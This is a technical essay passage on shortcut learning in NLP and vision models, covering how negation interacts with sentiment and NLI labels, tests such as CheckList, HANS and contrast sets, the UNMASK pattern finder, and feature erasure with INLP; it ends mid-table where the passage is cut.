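Qiu and colleagues used artificial data to control how hard a combination is and how much a simpler feature competes with it. One of their tasks is a longer version of the balanced film corpus. If "good" is +1 and "bad" is −1, and "not" counts as −1 when present and +1 when absent, the label is the product of the two numbers, called their parity. In a typical experiment, the core feature, which always gives the correct label, was the parity of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the parity of four others.

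They also used staircase functions, which depend on the sign of a sum like

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

A network gains nothing from partially solving a parity, because even nine of its ten numbers give no information about the label. In a staircase, x₁ alone gives some information, and each further step builds on the last. The time needed to learn a parity therefore grows exponentially with its length, while the time needed to learn a staircase grows much more slowly.

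The original film corpus is more like a staircase. A model can first learn the adjective, which alone gives the right answer 80% of the time, and then learn to correct that answer when "not" appears. Balancing the corpus removes the first step. This hardly matters with two words, but it suggests that removing every simple correlation from a dataset could make some longer combinations harder to learn.

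These experiments vary λ, the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the core feature. At λ = 0.5 the two are unrelated, so the only difficulty is learning the combination itself. Raising λ makes the spurious feature predictive, so it competes with the core feature. Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more, but even one almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. In the parity task, the training signal is much stronger for a short product than for a long one, so the network learns the four-number parity first.

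We can calculate how much this slows the rest of the learning. Once the network has made the best use of the spurious feature alone, it gives that feature's answer a probability of λ. It is then off by 1 − λ on the ordinary examples, which make up λ of the data, and by λ on the exceptions, which make up 1 − λ. The remaining signal is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 1/2 if there were no spurious correlation, so the core feature's learning speed is multiplied by

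4λ(1 − λ)

| λ | Relative speed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 |

This fits their finding that the correlation made little difference until λ reached about 0.8. They suspect another reason for the sudden slowdown is that what a network's neurons have learned about a strongly correlated spurious feature is hard to undo.

### What remains after the combination is learned

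The network used largely separate groups of neurons for the two features. Some neurons developed large weights on the spurious inputs early and kept them, while others slowly developed weights on the core inputs. Qiu and colleagues found signs of the same division in image networks. When they retrained the last layer of a Waterbirds network to identify either the bird or the background, 135 neurons mattered for the bird and 72 for the background, but only six for both.

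The spurious feature also persisted after the network had learned the core feature, provided λ was high. To see why, suppose the core neurons add γ to the score of the correct label. The spurious neurons add δ in the ordinary examples and subtract it in the exceptions. The log-loss is then

λ log(1 + exp(−γ − δ)) + (1 − λ) log(1 + exp(−γ + δ))

With λ = 0.9, the best value of δ is 2.20 when γ is zero, and it falls toward 1.10 as γ grows. Qiu and colleagues give the limit as zero, but minimising this formula gives half the starting value. So even a network that gets every example right can lower its loss by keeping the spurious feature. With λ = 0.6, the best value falls from 0.41 toward 0.20, which fits Qiu and colleagues' observation that weakly correlated features faded during training.

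In these tasks, the core and spurious features depend on different inputs. Qiu and colleagues point out that text datasets such as MultiNLI differ in this respect, because removing a negative word can change a sentence's meaning. The two features may be much harder to separate in such datasets.

### Unlimited and limited data

Qiu and colleagues' network learned the core feature at λ = 0.99 with an unlimited supply of new examples. By the formula, learning at that setting is about 25 times slower than without the correlation. If every step uses new examples, training for 25 times as many steps also provides 25 times as many examples, including new exceptions to the correlation. With a fixed dataset, the extra steps only repeat the exceptions it already contains.

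Qiu and colleagues' results were worse with limited data. When they trained networks on 20,000 examples of a parity task, many learned the core feature poorly, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. In a difficult staircase task with 60,000 examples, a network trained at λ = 0.5 reached about 88% accuracy on balanced data, compared with about 78% for one trained at λ = 0.9. Nothing was confounded at λ = 0.5, but accuracy was still well below 100% because the combination was too hard to learn fully from 60,000 examples.

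Image networks pretrained on a large general dataset were much less sensitive to λ and to the complexity of the spurious feature. Such networks often represent the core feature well from the start, so they have less to learn from the new data. This is a reason to expect fewer failures of this kind from large pretrained language models, as long as their pretraining included enough examples of the interaction in question.

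### "Not only good"

Some interactions are rare even in very large collections of text. The rule that solves the film corpus, which reverses the adjective whenever "not" is present, fails on all of these invented sentences:

| Construction | Example | Rule's answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double negation | "It isn't true that the film is not good." | negative | positive |
| "Not only" | "The film is not only good but moving." | negative | positive |
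| Negation scope | "The film that did not win is good." | negative | positive |
| Sarcasm | "Good, if you enjoy watching paint dry." | positive | negative |

Each of them requires the model to take account of more than "not" and an adjective. In the third, for example, "not" applies to "win" and leaves "good" alone. (Linguists call the part of a sentence that a negation applies to its scope.)

Suppose we add five sentences of each of these kinds to the balanced corpus. The simple rule would still score 98%, so a model would gain only two points by learning all four constructions. It could also gain those two points by memorising the 20 sentences. This can happen even with unbiased data, because any construction that is rare in the language will be rare in an accurate sample of it.

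### How many counterexamples are enough?

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested how many exceptions a model needs before it stops relying on a simpler feature. In most of their training examples, the target feature (which determines the label) and the spurious feature were either both present or both absent, so either one was enough to predict the label. They added counterexamples that had only the spurious feature, which made up from 0% to 50% of the data.

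The researchers expected the answer to depend on how easily a model can extract each feature. To measure this, they trained a classifier to detect the feature and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels with the classifier's help. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits.

In their first experiment, a small network read sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, counterexamples making up 0.1% of the 200,000 sequences were enough to eliminate the errors. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the data contradicted the shortcut.

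They then fine-tuned pretrained language models (trained them further for a specific task) on 2,000 grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One of their 20 pairs of features involves negation scope. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical because "ever" is within the scope of "no". "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" also contains a negation, but it is ungrammatical because "ever" is outside the scope of "not". A model that only checks for a negation word would accept both sentences.

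Across the 20 pairs, the easier the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model. When they had no spurious feature to rely on, both models could learn every target feature almost perfectly. Their failures therefore came from using an easier feature, not from being unable to detect the right one. Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown that ease of extraction causes the difference in how many counterexamples a model needs.

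Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2 with rewards instead of correct answers. The model had to write positive text if a prompt had the target feature and negative text if it didn't. In three tasks with increasingly hard target features, 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data had to be counterexamples before the model could handle prompts that had only the spurious feature. In the hardest task, training with that many counterexamples made the model do much worse on prompts that had both features, possibly because it had learned to write negative text every time.

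So the number of counterexamples a model needs is not fixed. It is also unclear whether their share of the training data or their absolute number matters more. One percent is only 20 sentences in the grammar experiment but would be thousands in a large NLI dataset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers rarely run experiments that control the training data at realistic scales, because of the cost.

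Results from ordinary datasets suggest that a few well-chosen examples can help. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that more counterexamples make models more robust. It also cites earlier work in which adding a few difficult examples greatly improved results on HANS and PAWS, two challenge sets in which sentences can share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. Writing such examples usually requires knowing the shortcut in advance, so the study instead tested training on several related tasks at once.

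Another approach is to find the exceptions already in the data. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) used simple models to find training examples that those models had trouble retaining, then trained BERT further on those examples. BERT improved on HANS and lost a little accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples. This approach can only work for constructions that appear in the training data.

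### Learning from a different task

The examples that teach an interaction don't have to be counterexamples in the task itself. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves "does" to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". The two rules gave the same result on every question example in training.

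The models also had to copy some statements unchanged. When none of these statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" above, all 50 models failed to learn the correct rule. When all the statements had such a clause, most of the models learned the rule. Copying doesn't involve moving any verb, but predicting the words of a statement with such a clause requires a model to keep track of which verb belongs to which subject. Every model scored 100% on ordinary test questions, so those questions didn't show which models had learned the correct rule.

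With a mixture of statements, the rule a model learned depended largely on chance. Models trained on the same data with different random starting weights could end up using either rule, and some kept switching between the two throughout training.

Pretraining may help models handle rare uses of negation. A sentiment dataset might have only five sentences with "not only", but a model could have already learned how the phrase works from novels and news articles. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that RoBERTa comes to rely more on grammatical features than on superficial ones, but only after a great deal of pretraining.

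### How the two causes make each other worse

Confounding removes the examples from which a model learns the interaction. The balanced film corpus has 250 "not bad" sentences, the original has 60, and the confounded one has 10. If one in 20 "not bad" sentences used an unusual construction, the original corpus would have about three of those, and the confounded one would probably have none.

Real datasets have the same problem. In the version of MultiNLI described earlier, only 0.7% of the training examples are entailments with one of four negation words. A model has to learn from those examples every way a negated hypothesis can follow from its premise. Sometimes the premise contains the same negation, and sometimes it contains an opposite, as when "Everyone stayed silent" entails "Nobody spoke". The workers' habit of using negation for contradictions made words like "not" more predictive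 of contradiction and left fewer examples that could correct the resulting mistake.

Conversely, a model that hasn't learned the interaction has more to gain from the confounded word. In the confounded film corpus, the crude rule is right for 95% of the sentences with "not". With that rule as the spurious feature in Qiu and colleagues' formula, its best weight is 2.94 for a model that has learned nothing about the interaction, and about half that for one that has learned it well.

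Removing the confounding therefore may not be enough. If a developer cut the confounded corpus down to equal groups, ten sentences of each kind would remain. "Not" would no longer predict the label, but the model would have only 40 sentences to learn what the word does.

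## How can one test whether a model uses a necessary feature properly?

The usual test for a shortcut is to change the suspected feature and see whether the model's answer changes. This works for irrelevant features such as a director's name, because the correct label stays the same.

Deleting "not" doesn't show whether a model uses the word properly. A model that reads "The film is not good" correctly will change its answer when the word is removed, but so will a model that treats every "not" as a sign of negative sentiment. As Joshi and colleagues point out, changing a feature shows only whether the model's answer depends on it. To find out whether the feature is enough to determine the answer, a tester has to keep it and change the words around it.

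### Four sentences instead of two

The smallest test that does both uses "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" in otherwise identical sentences. Let s be the model's score for a sentence, with scores above zero meaning "positive". The word "not" then has two effects:

effect on "good" = s("not good") − s("good")

effect on "bad" = s("not bad") − s("bad")

A model that understands "not" should lower the score of "good" and raise the score of "bad". The difference between the effects measures the interaction:

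interaction = effect on "bad" − effect on "good"

In a model that only adds up word weights, "not" changes the scores of "good" and "bad" by the same amount, so the interaction is always zero. With weights of 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and −2 for "not", adding "not" lowers the score of "good" from 1 to −1 and the score of "bad" from −1 to −3. Only the label for "good" changes, because "bad" is already negative, so a tester who saw only labels might conclude that the model takes context into account.

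A model can also show a large interaction and still mislabel sentences. Suppose it gives the four sentences scores of 3, 1, −3 and −1. "Not" moves both adjectives in the right direction and the interaction is 4, but the model still labels "not good" positive. Counting the groups of four in which every label is right reveals this failure. The crude rule that labels every sentence containing "not" as negative gets 75% of the sentences right but no complete group. Random guessing would get one group in 16 right.

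Many published tests use only pairs of examples with opposite labels. This is how the three rules for the film corpus do on each such pair:

| Pair | Ignore "not" | "Not" is always negative | Combine the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" and "bad" | both right | both right | both right |
| "good" and "not good" | one right | both right | both right |
| "bad" and "not bad" | one right | one right | both right |
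| "not good" and "not bad" | both wrong | one right | both right |

The crude rule passes every pair that leaves out "not bad", which is also the rarest of the four in the film corpus.

In NLI, the premise supplies the context:

| Premise | "Somebody is in the pool" | "Nobody is in the pool" |
|---|---|---|
| "A boy is swimming in the pool" | entailment | contradiction |
| "The pool is empty" | contradiction | entailment |

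A model that has learned to connect "nobody" with contradiction gets the bottom right pair wrong. A model that ignores the premise gets at most half of the four right.

### Aircraft that are not private

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the software engineering practice of checking how a program behaves without looking inside it. Their method, CheckList, has three kinds of test. In a minimum functionality test, the model labels simple sentences whose correct labels are obvious. In an invariance test, a change such as a new place name should not affect the model's answer. In a directional test, a change should move the score in a known direction, as when a tester adds "You are lame" to a message to an airline. In their example chart for a sentiment system, they mark invariance "N/A" for negation and use minimum functionality tests instead.

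They generated these sentences from templates and gave them to three commercial systems and to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system got wrong. For a negated complaint, they counted either "positive" or "neutral" as correct.

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That is a private aircraft" | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
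| "This aircraft is not private" | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated praise with neutral words in between | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

The two aircraft rows compare similar sentences with and without "not". The commercial systems rarely misjudged a neutral sentence unless it contained a negation, so negation probably caused their mistakes. The comparison is uninformative for BERT and RoBERTa because their training data had only positive and negative labels, and they failed on most neutral sentences even without "not".

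Ordinary test data did not reveal these weaknesses. BERT and RoBERTa got 91.5% and 93.9% right on the film-review examples that contained negation. Microsoft's team already had its own negation benchmark, but tested negation more thoroughly in a five-hour CheckList session and found many previously unknown faults in its system.

Ribeiro and colleagues also came close to a four-way test with pairs of questions, where the model decides whether both ask the same thing. RoBERTa made no errors on pairs like becoming "a biased person" and becoming "a person who is not biased", which differ in meaning. But it failed on 88.6% of pairs like "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative", which mean the same. BERT failed on 18.6% of the first kind of pair and 81.6% of the second.

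These figures would fit a crude rule that two questions differ whenever only one contains "not", but that rule wouldn't explain why RoBERTa also failed on every pair like "more optimistic" and "less pessimistic". The model may therefore have difficulty with opposites rather than negation.

### Small edits to real examples

Templates are easy to control but don't look much like real reviews. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead edited real test examples from ten datasets. Researchers who knew each task well made small changes that usually altered the correct label. An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model's consistency is the percentage of sets in which it gets every example right.

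On IMDb film reviews, BERT scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited versions, but its consistency (the share of sets in which it got both versions right) was only 77.8%. Human accuracy was about 94% on both versions. If BERT's first two scores are for the same reviews, then in nearly all of the other 22% of sets it must have got exactly one version right, which means it gave the same answer to two reviews with opposite labels.

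Some models did far worse. One program for analysing grammar had a consistency of 17.3% when deciding which word a phrase belongs to, although it does very well on a standard test of grammatical analysis. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", for example, "with great urgency" goes with "demanded".

The consistency score resembles the count of complete groups in the four-way test, but each set of film reviews has only two versions. The editors often changed several phrases at once, so one can't tell which word caused a mistake. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong but can't confirm that it is right. They also warn editors against adding difficulties that the original test didn't have.

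### What else does HANS measure?

The challenge set HANS seems to test whether a model uses a necessary feature properly. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) created it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to find out whether NLI models assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. It also covers two narrower assumptions: that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words (the subsequence heuristic), and that it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it (the constituent heuristic). For example, "The judge beside the lawyer slept" contains the run "the lawyer slept" but doesn't entail it, and "If the singer left, the guests stayed" doesn't entail its clause "the singer left". Models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, performed very poorly on HANS.

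Every hypothesis in HANS overlaps completely with its premise, whatever the label. This holds overlap, the necessary feature, fixed, as a test of sufficiency should. But then something other than overlap has to change the label, and the model has to interpret that correctly too. Joshi and colleagues note that HANS relies on constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers" and the adverb in "Probably the artists saw the authors".

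To see how much this matters, they compared HANS with MultiNLI examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise:

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MultiNLI, entailment | MultiNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

Judging by HANS, RoBERTa relies heavily on overlap. Judging by MultiNLI, it hardly does.

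Ravuru and Srivastava's results support the view that HANS measures more than overlap. Their smaller RoBERTa model got 81% of the non-entailments right in the general overlap category, but only 30% in the subsequence category and 41% in the constituent category. Overlap is complete in all three, so it can't explain the differences in accuracy.

The MultiNLI figure may overstate the model's ability, though. An easy way to write a non-entailment from a premise's own words is to copy the premise and insert "not", so a model could get some of these examples right by treating negation as a sign of contradiction.

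On HANS examples it couldn't handle, RoBERTa leaned strongly toward "entailment". It got nearly all the entailments right and almost half of the non-entailments wrong. A useful control would keep the difficult construction but change the words, for instance by pairing "Probably the artists saw the authors" with "The painters noticed the writers". A model that called this an entailment too would be mishandling "probably", while one that made the mistake only when the words matched would be relying on word overlap.

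### The same hypothesis with a new premise

Another way to hold a feature fixed is to leave the whole hypothesis alone and rewrite the premise, as Srikanth and Rudinger did for *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They edited 300 SNLI examples, 50 for each possible change of label. A RoBERTa model that read both sentences then predicted the new label with this accuracy:

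| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

A simple model that used only words and short phrases got 16% of the edited examples right, so the edits hadn't introduced obvious new clues.

The 90% is encouraging for negation, because SNLI hypotheses with words like "nobody" are mostly contradictions, and RoBERTa usually predicted entailment when a new premise had turned a contradiction into an entailment. But Srikanth and Rudinger don't report results separately for hypotheses with negation. The 42% also shows that the "they don't" in their title is too strong.

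The researchers behind *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* found a way to test attention to the premise without writing new ones. They swapped in a random premise from the same dataset, which almost always made the correct label neutral, and counted how often a model abandoned its earlier answer of "entailment" or "contradiction". Models trained on the small entailment dataset RTE did so 97% to 100% of the time, but models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time. (They left out SNLI because "neutral" was correct for only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked. Its premises are picture captions, which often seem to describe the same man or woman.)

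Adding swapped pairs to the training data raised one model's score from 71.5% to 99.7% without reducing its ordinary accuracy. This improvement is hard to interpret because a random premise usually shares few words with the hypothesis. The researchers acknowledge that a model could therefore score almost perfectly on their test by relying on word overlap.

### Finding patterns automatically

All of these tests require someone to suspect a feature first. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's system, uses a language model to suggest features instead. They gave GPT-4o batches of MultiNLI examples without their labels, from a sample of 5,000, and asked it to propose spurious surface patterns. It also wrote each pattern as a line of code, so that a computer could check exactly which examples contained it. After the system removed duplicates and faulty code, 172 of the 625 proposals remained.

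They then split the sample in two and kept a pattern only if it had a statistically significant association with the same label in both parts. The odds of that label also had to be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it. Of the ten patterns they selected, three measured lexical overlap, one compared the lengths of the two sentences, and six involved negation or absolute words such as "always" and "never".

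The first test of whether models used these patterns consisted of examples that contained a pattern but for which the pattern's usual label was wrong. BERT and RoBERTa predicted that label too often for all ten patterns.

As a second check, GPT-4o edited examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the label without knowing what it was supposed to be. A pattern counted as a shortcut if its removal lowered the model's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant. The changes in the table appear to be BERT's:

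| Pattern | Associated label | Average change in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three measures of lexical overlap | entailment | −11.4 to −15.0 | both models |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | −11.1 | both models |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | −7.9 | both models |
| A word like "never" or "nothing" in only one of the sentences | contradiction | −8.6 | both models |
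| Three other combinations with negation or absolute words | contradiction | −6.7 to −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | −7.4 | neither |

This makes nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The last pattern had the strongest association with its label of all ten, and Ravuru and Srivastava use it to argue that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a pattern that is strongly associated with a label. But the average change for this pattern was almost as large as for ordinary negation words. It failed the test largely because there were only 27 usable edits, compared with 421 for negation, and they estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

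Possible label errors also make the confirmed patterns less certain. When a human reviewer checked 50 of the NLI edits strictly, only 45 had kept the correct label. The errors were subtle shifts toward neutral, as when "never" became "rarely". If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect model that was sure of every answer would show an average drop of 10 points, more than the 7.9 for negation. The five cases were borderline, so their real effect is probably smaller. RoBERTa's scores dropped by less than three points on three patterns with the same edits, which also suggests that label errors don't explain everything, but some of the measured drop may be correct behaviour.

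The edits also often removed several patterns at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat the figure for each pattern as an upper limit on that pattern's own contribution.

By comparison, removing sentiment words from film reviews changed the model's probabilities by less than one point on average.

### Better scores, toxic comments and refusals

Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns to retrain the models. Their best method for NLI gives a model less credit in training for answers that a simpler model can predict from the patterns alone. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%, and lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples by at most 1.2 points. BERT still misclassified most non-entailments in the subsequence and constituent categories.

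For negation, the more direct evidence comes from neutral MultiNLI examples that contain a negation word, which a model that always answers "contradiction" would get wrong. The same method raised BERT's accuracy on these examples from 62% to 73% and RoBERTa's from 71% to 77%, though there were only 87 of them.

On the toxic-comment benchmark CivilComments, UNMASK confirmed all ten selected patterns for both models. Six of these patterns contained words for religious, racial or other groups, and together they covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked. Retraining each model's last layer on examples balanced with these patterns raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59% to 72% for BERT and from 56% to 72% for RoBERTa. Earlier researchers had reached 70% using hand-labelled groups.

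But removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. An insult is part of what makes a comment toxic, much as "terrible" is part of what makes a review negative. It seems inconsistent to treat insults as shortcuts but sentiment words as part of the task.

Finally, they searched RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. In one part, answers of more than 300 words were much more likely to be rejected. In the safety part, when a prompt involved personal information, every answer with a refusal phrase was preferred in the data used for confirmation. They didn't test any reward model, so these are only patterns in the data. Refusing to give out someone's personal information may also be what makes an answer better.

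### Removing the word or changing the meaning

Ravuru and Srivastava call negation logically independent of the NLI label, while Joshi and colleagues call it necessary. Joshi and colleagues replace "not" with another word and let the meaning change, so "not good" might become "also good". Ravuru and Srivastava instead remove the negation word and keep the meaning, so "not good" might become "bad".

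Both edits are easy to try on the film corpus. The table shows whether each rule changes its answer, using simple deletion for the edit that changes the meaning:

| | "not good" → "good" | "not bad" → "bad" | "not good" → "bad" | "not bad" → "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the answer change? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ignore "not" | no | no | yes | yes |
| "Not" is always negative | yes | no | no | yes |
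| Combine the words | yes | yes | no | no |

The crude rule reacts correctly to both edits of "not good" and wrongly to both edits of "not bad", so whether a test exposes the rule depends more on the choice of sentence than on the choice of edit.

This is a weakness in UNMASK's test of negation, because the edited examples all had the label associated with the pattern. They were contradictions with a negation word, which a crude rule gets right, just as it gets "not good" right. A model that understood the new wording would still answer "contradiction", and the edit could reveal only a loss of confidence. Editing entailments and neutral pairs that contain negation would be more informative. Ravuru and Srivastava use such examples in their first check, but don't edit them.

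An edit that keeps a sentence's meaning also tends to keep its negation. In one of their examples, the original hypothesis denies that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form" because the style is "unknown". The code counts the negation as removed because its word list includes "no" and "can't" but omits "cannot". Such an edit can show whether a model gives particular words too much weight, but not whether it understands negation. Veitch and colleagues had a similar change in mind, in which the writer makes the same point in different words.

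This resolves much of the disagreement, because the label can depend on the negation without depending on the particular word that expresses it.

If an edit changes the correct label but not the model's answer, the model has missed something. If both change, the model may be reading correctly or following the crude rule. The result also varies with the replacement word, as PN does. If an edit changes the model's answer but not the correct label, the model may depend too much on the original word or process the new wording incorrectly. If neither changes, the crude rule could still be responsible. Making both edits in both contexts lets a tester distinguish all three rules.

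### Age in a chest X-ray

A patient's age raises the same problem in medicine. Many diseases become more common with age, so a model that reads scans may be right to take age into account. But it could rely on age so heavily that it misses disease in younger patients. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to tell whether a model's use of an attribute like age is a shortcut.

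Researchers could not remove a patient's age from an X-ray the way they could delete the word "not" from a sentence, so they changed the model instead. They trained networks to recognise a medical condition and predict age at the same time, and adjusted how the age task influenced training to produce models that encoded age more or less strongly. They then measured how well age could be predicted from each model's internal representation and how much the model's performance differed across groups.

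If the inequality grows as the model encodes age more strongly, this is evidence that the model uses age as a shortcut. If the two are unrelated, the inequality probably has another cause, and removing age information from the model is unlikely to help. Brown and colleagues applied the test to chest X-rays and skin conditions, and found cases where shortcut learning did not cause the inequality.

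Finding age in a model's representation doesn't show whether the model uses it properly. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, cites evidence that simple probes can often recover sensitive attributes from such representations. It also cites work in which the scanner model strongly predicted hip fractures. Any dependence on the scanner is a fault, because the scanner doesn't affect whether a bone is broken. But age does affect the risk of a fracture, so a tester has to examine how the model uses it.

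Equal performance across age groups doesn't prove proper use either, since a model could ignore age and do equally badly for everyone. One way to apply the four-way test is to look separately at younger and older patients with and without the disease. A model that relies too heavily on age will tend to miss the disease in younger patients and wrongly report it in healthy older ones.

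## What happens when a necessary feature is balanced away or erased?

When a model misuses a feature, developers often either balance the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label or erase the feature from the model's internal representation. Both remedies make sense for a feature the model doesn't need, such as a director's name. Joshi and colleagues tried both on an irrelevant feature and on a necessary one, using RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019.

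Their irrelevant feature was "!!" at the end of the hypothesis. They edited MultiNLI so that a quarter of the examples had these marks and 90% of the marked examples were neutral. Their necessary feature was lexical overlap, which they called high if more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise, and low if less than 20% did.

### Training on one group and testing on the other

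For each feature, they divided the examples into two groups, such as high and low overlap, and discarded examples until all three labels were equally common within each group. Then they trained a model on one group and tested it on both.

Which group a model trained on mattered little for punctuation but a lot for overlap. Models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments.

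Confounding can't explain this, because overlap did not predict the label in the training data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. A model needs to know that "whole" and "entire" mean the same thing to see that "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week", but it needs to know that northern Canada is cold to see that a man who lives there lives in a cold place.

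For a more extreme example, suppose a model trains only on 60 "not good" and 60 "not bad" sentences from the film corpus. "Not" is in all of them, so its presence can't predict the label. The model can get all 120 right by learning that "good" means negative and "bad" means positive, but it will then get every sentence without "not" wrong. This wouldn't happen if the sentences had "!!" instead of "not", because "good!!" has the same label as "good".

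This test is harsher than ordinary balancing, which keeps both groups in the training data. A model trained without any low-overlap examples has had little chance to learn how to handle them. The experiment shows that a model can treat two groups very differently even if neither group's labels are skewed, but it doesn't show that balancing fails in normal use.

### Telling the two causes apart

Balancing removes the confounding but doesn't make the interaction easier to learn, so a developer could use it to find out which of the two causes a model's mistakes. They could train one model on balanced data that includes both groups and, because discarding examples can itself do harm, another on a random sample of the same size. If the balanced model still fails on sentences like "not bad", confounding is probably not the main cause, and the model needs more such examples.

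Success is harder to interpret because balancing may help a model learn the interaction as well as remove the confounding. Joshi and colleagues point out that positive examples with negation often contain difficult constructions, such as double negation. Balancing gives those examples more influence.

A more precise version retrains only the model's last layer on balanced data. That layer takes a weighted sum of what the earlier layers have computed, so it can't learn to combine "not" and "bad". If retraining it fixes the mistakes, the earlier layers must already have represented the combination, and the last layer was giving it too little weight.

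In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used this technique on six datasets. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy in the worst group, while group DRO, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss, reached 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both models, accuracy in the worst group was 91.1% for ordinary training and 90% for group DRO. The results were similar on the other datasets, including MultiNLI, where the suspect feature was negation words. So ordinary training had learned the necessary information about as well as group DRO, though this doesn't mean that either method had learned the rarer uses of negation.

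### Erasing a feature one direction at a time

To erase features, Joshi and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). INLP works on the list of numbers that a model computes for each input (1,024 numbers in RoBERTa-large).

INLP begins by training a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to decide whether the input has the feature. If x is the list of numbers and w is the list of weights, the method then replaces x with

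x′ = x − ( (w · x) / (w · w) ) w

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For example, if x = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w · x = 2 and x′ = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's sum for x′ is zero, as it is for every other input after this step, so the probe has become useless.

Other combinations of the numbers usually still carry some information about the feature. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the altered lists, removes what that probe uses, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. Each round removes one dimension if the feature is a yes-or-no property. The developer then trains a new last layer to do the original task with what remains.

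The method removes only information that a linear classifier can use. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of it to word vectors (lists of numbers that represent single words) to remove information about gender. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85%.

Joshi and colleagues applied INLP to models they had already trained on balanced data. They looked mainly at examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as non-entailments with high overlap. After about 300 rounds, the probes could largely no longer detect overlap, and accuracy on these examples fell sharply, while average accuracy fell less. Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy. Erasing negation had an intermediate effect. Accuracy stayed much higher than it did when overlap was erased, but eventually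 dropped suddenly.

### How erasing "not" can erase the answer

Joshi and colleagues explain the loss by saying that a necessary feature forms composites with other features, so removing it removes the composites too. This can happen, but it depends on the data used to train the probes. Suppose a model represents each film sentence with three numbers:

| Sentence contains | Adjective | Negation | Label |
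|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "not good" | 1 | −1 | −1 |
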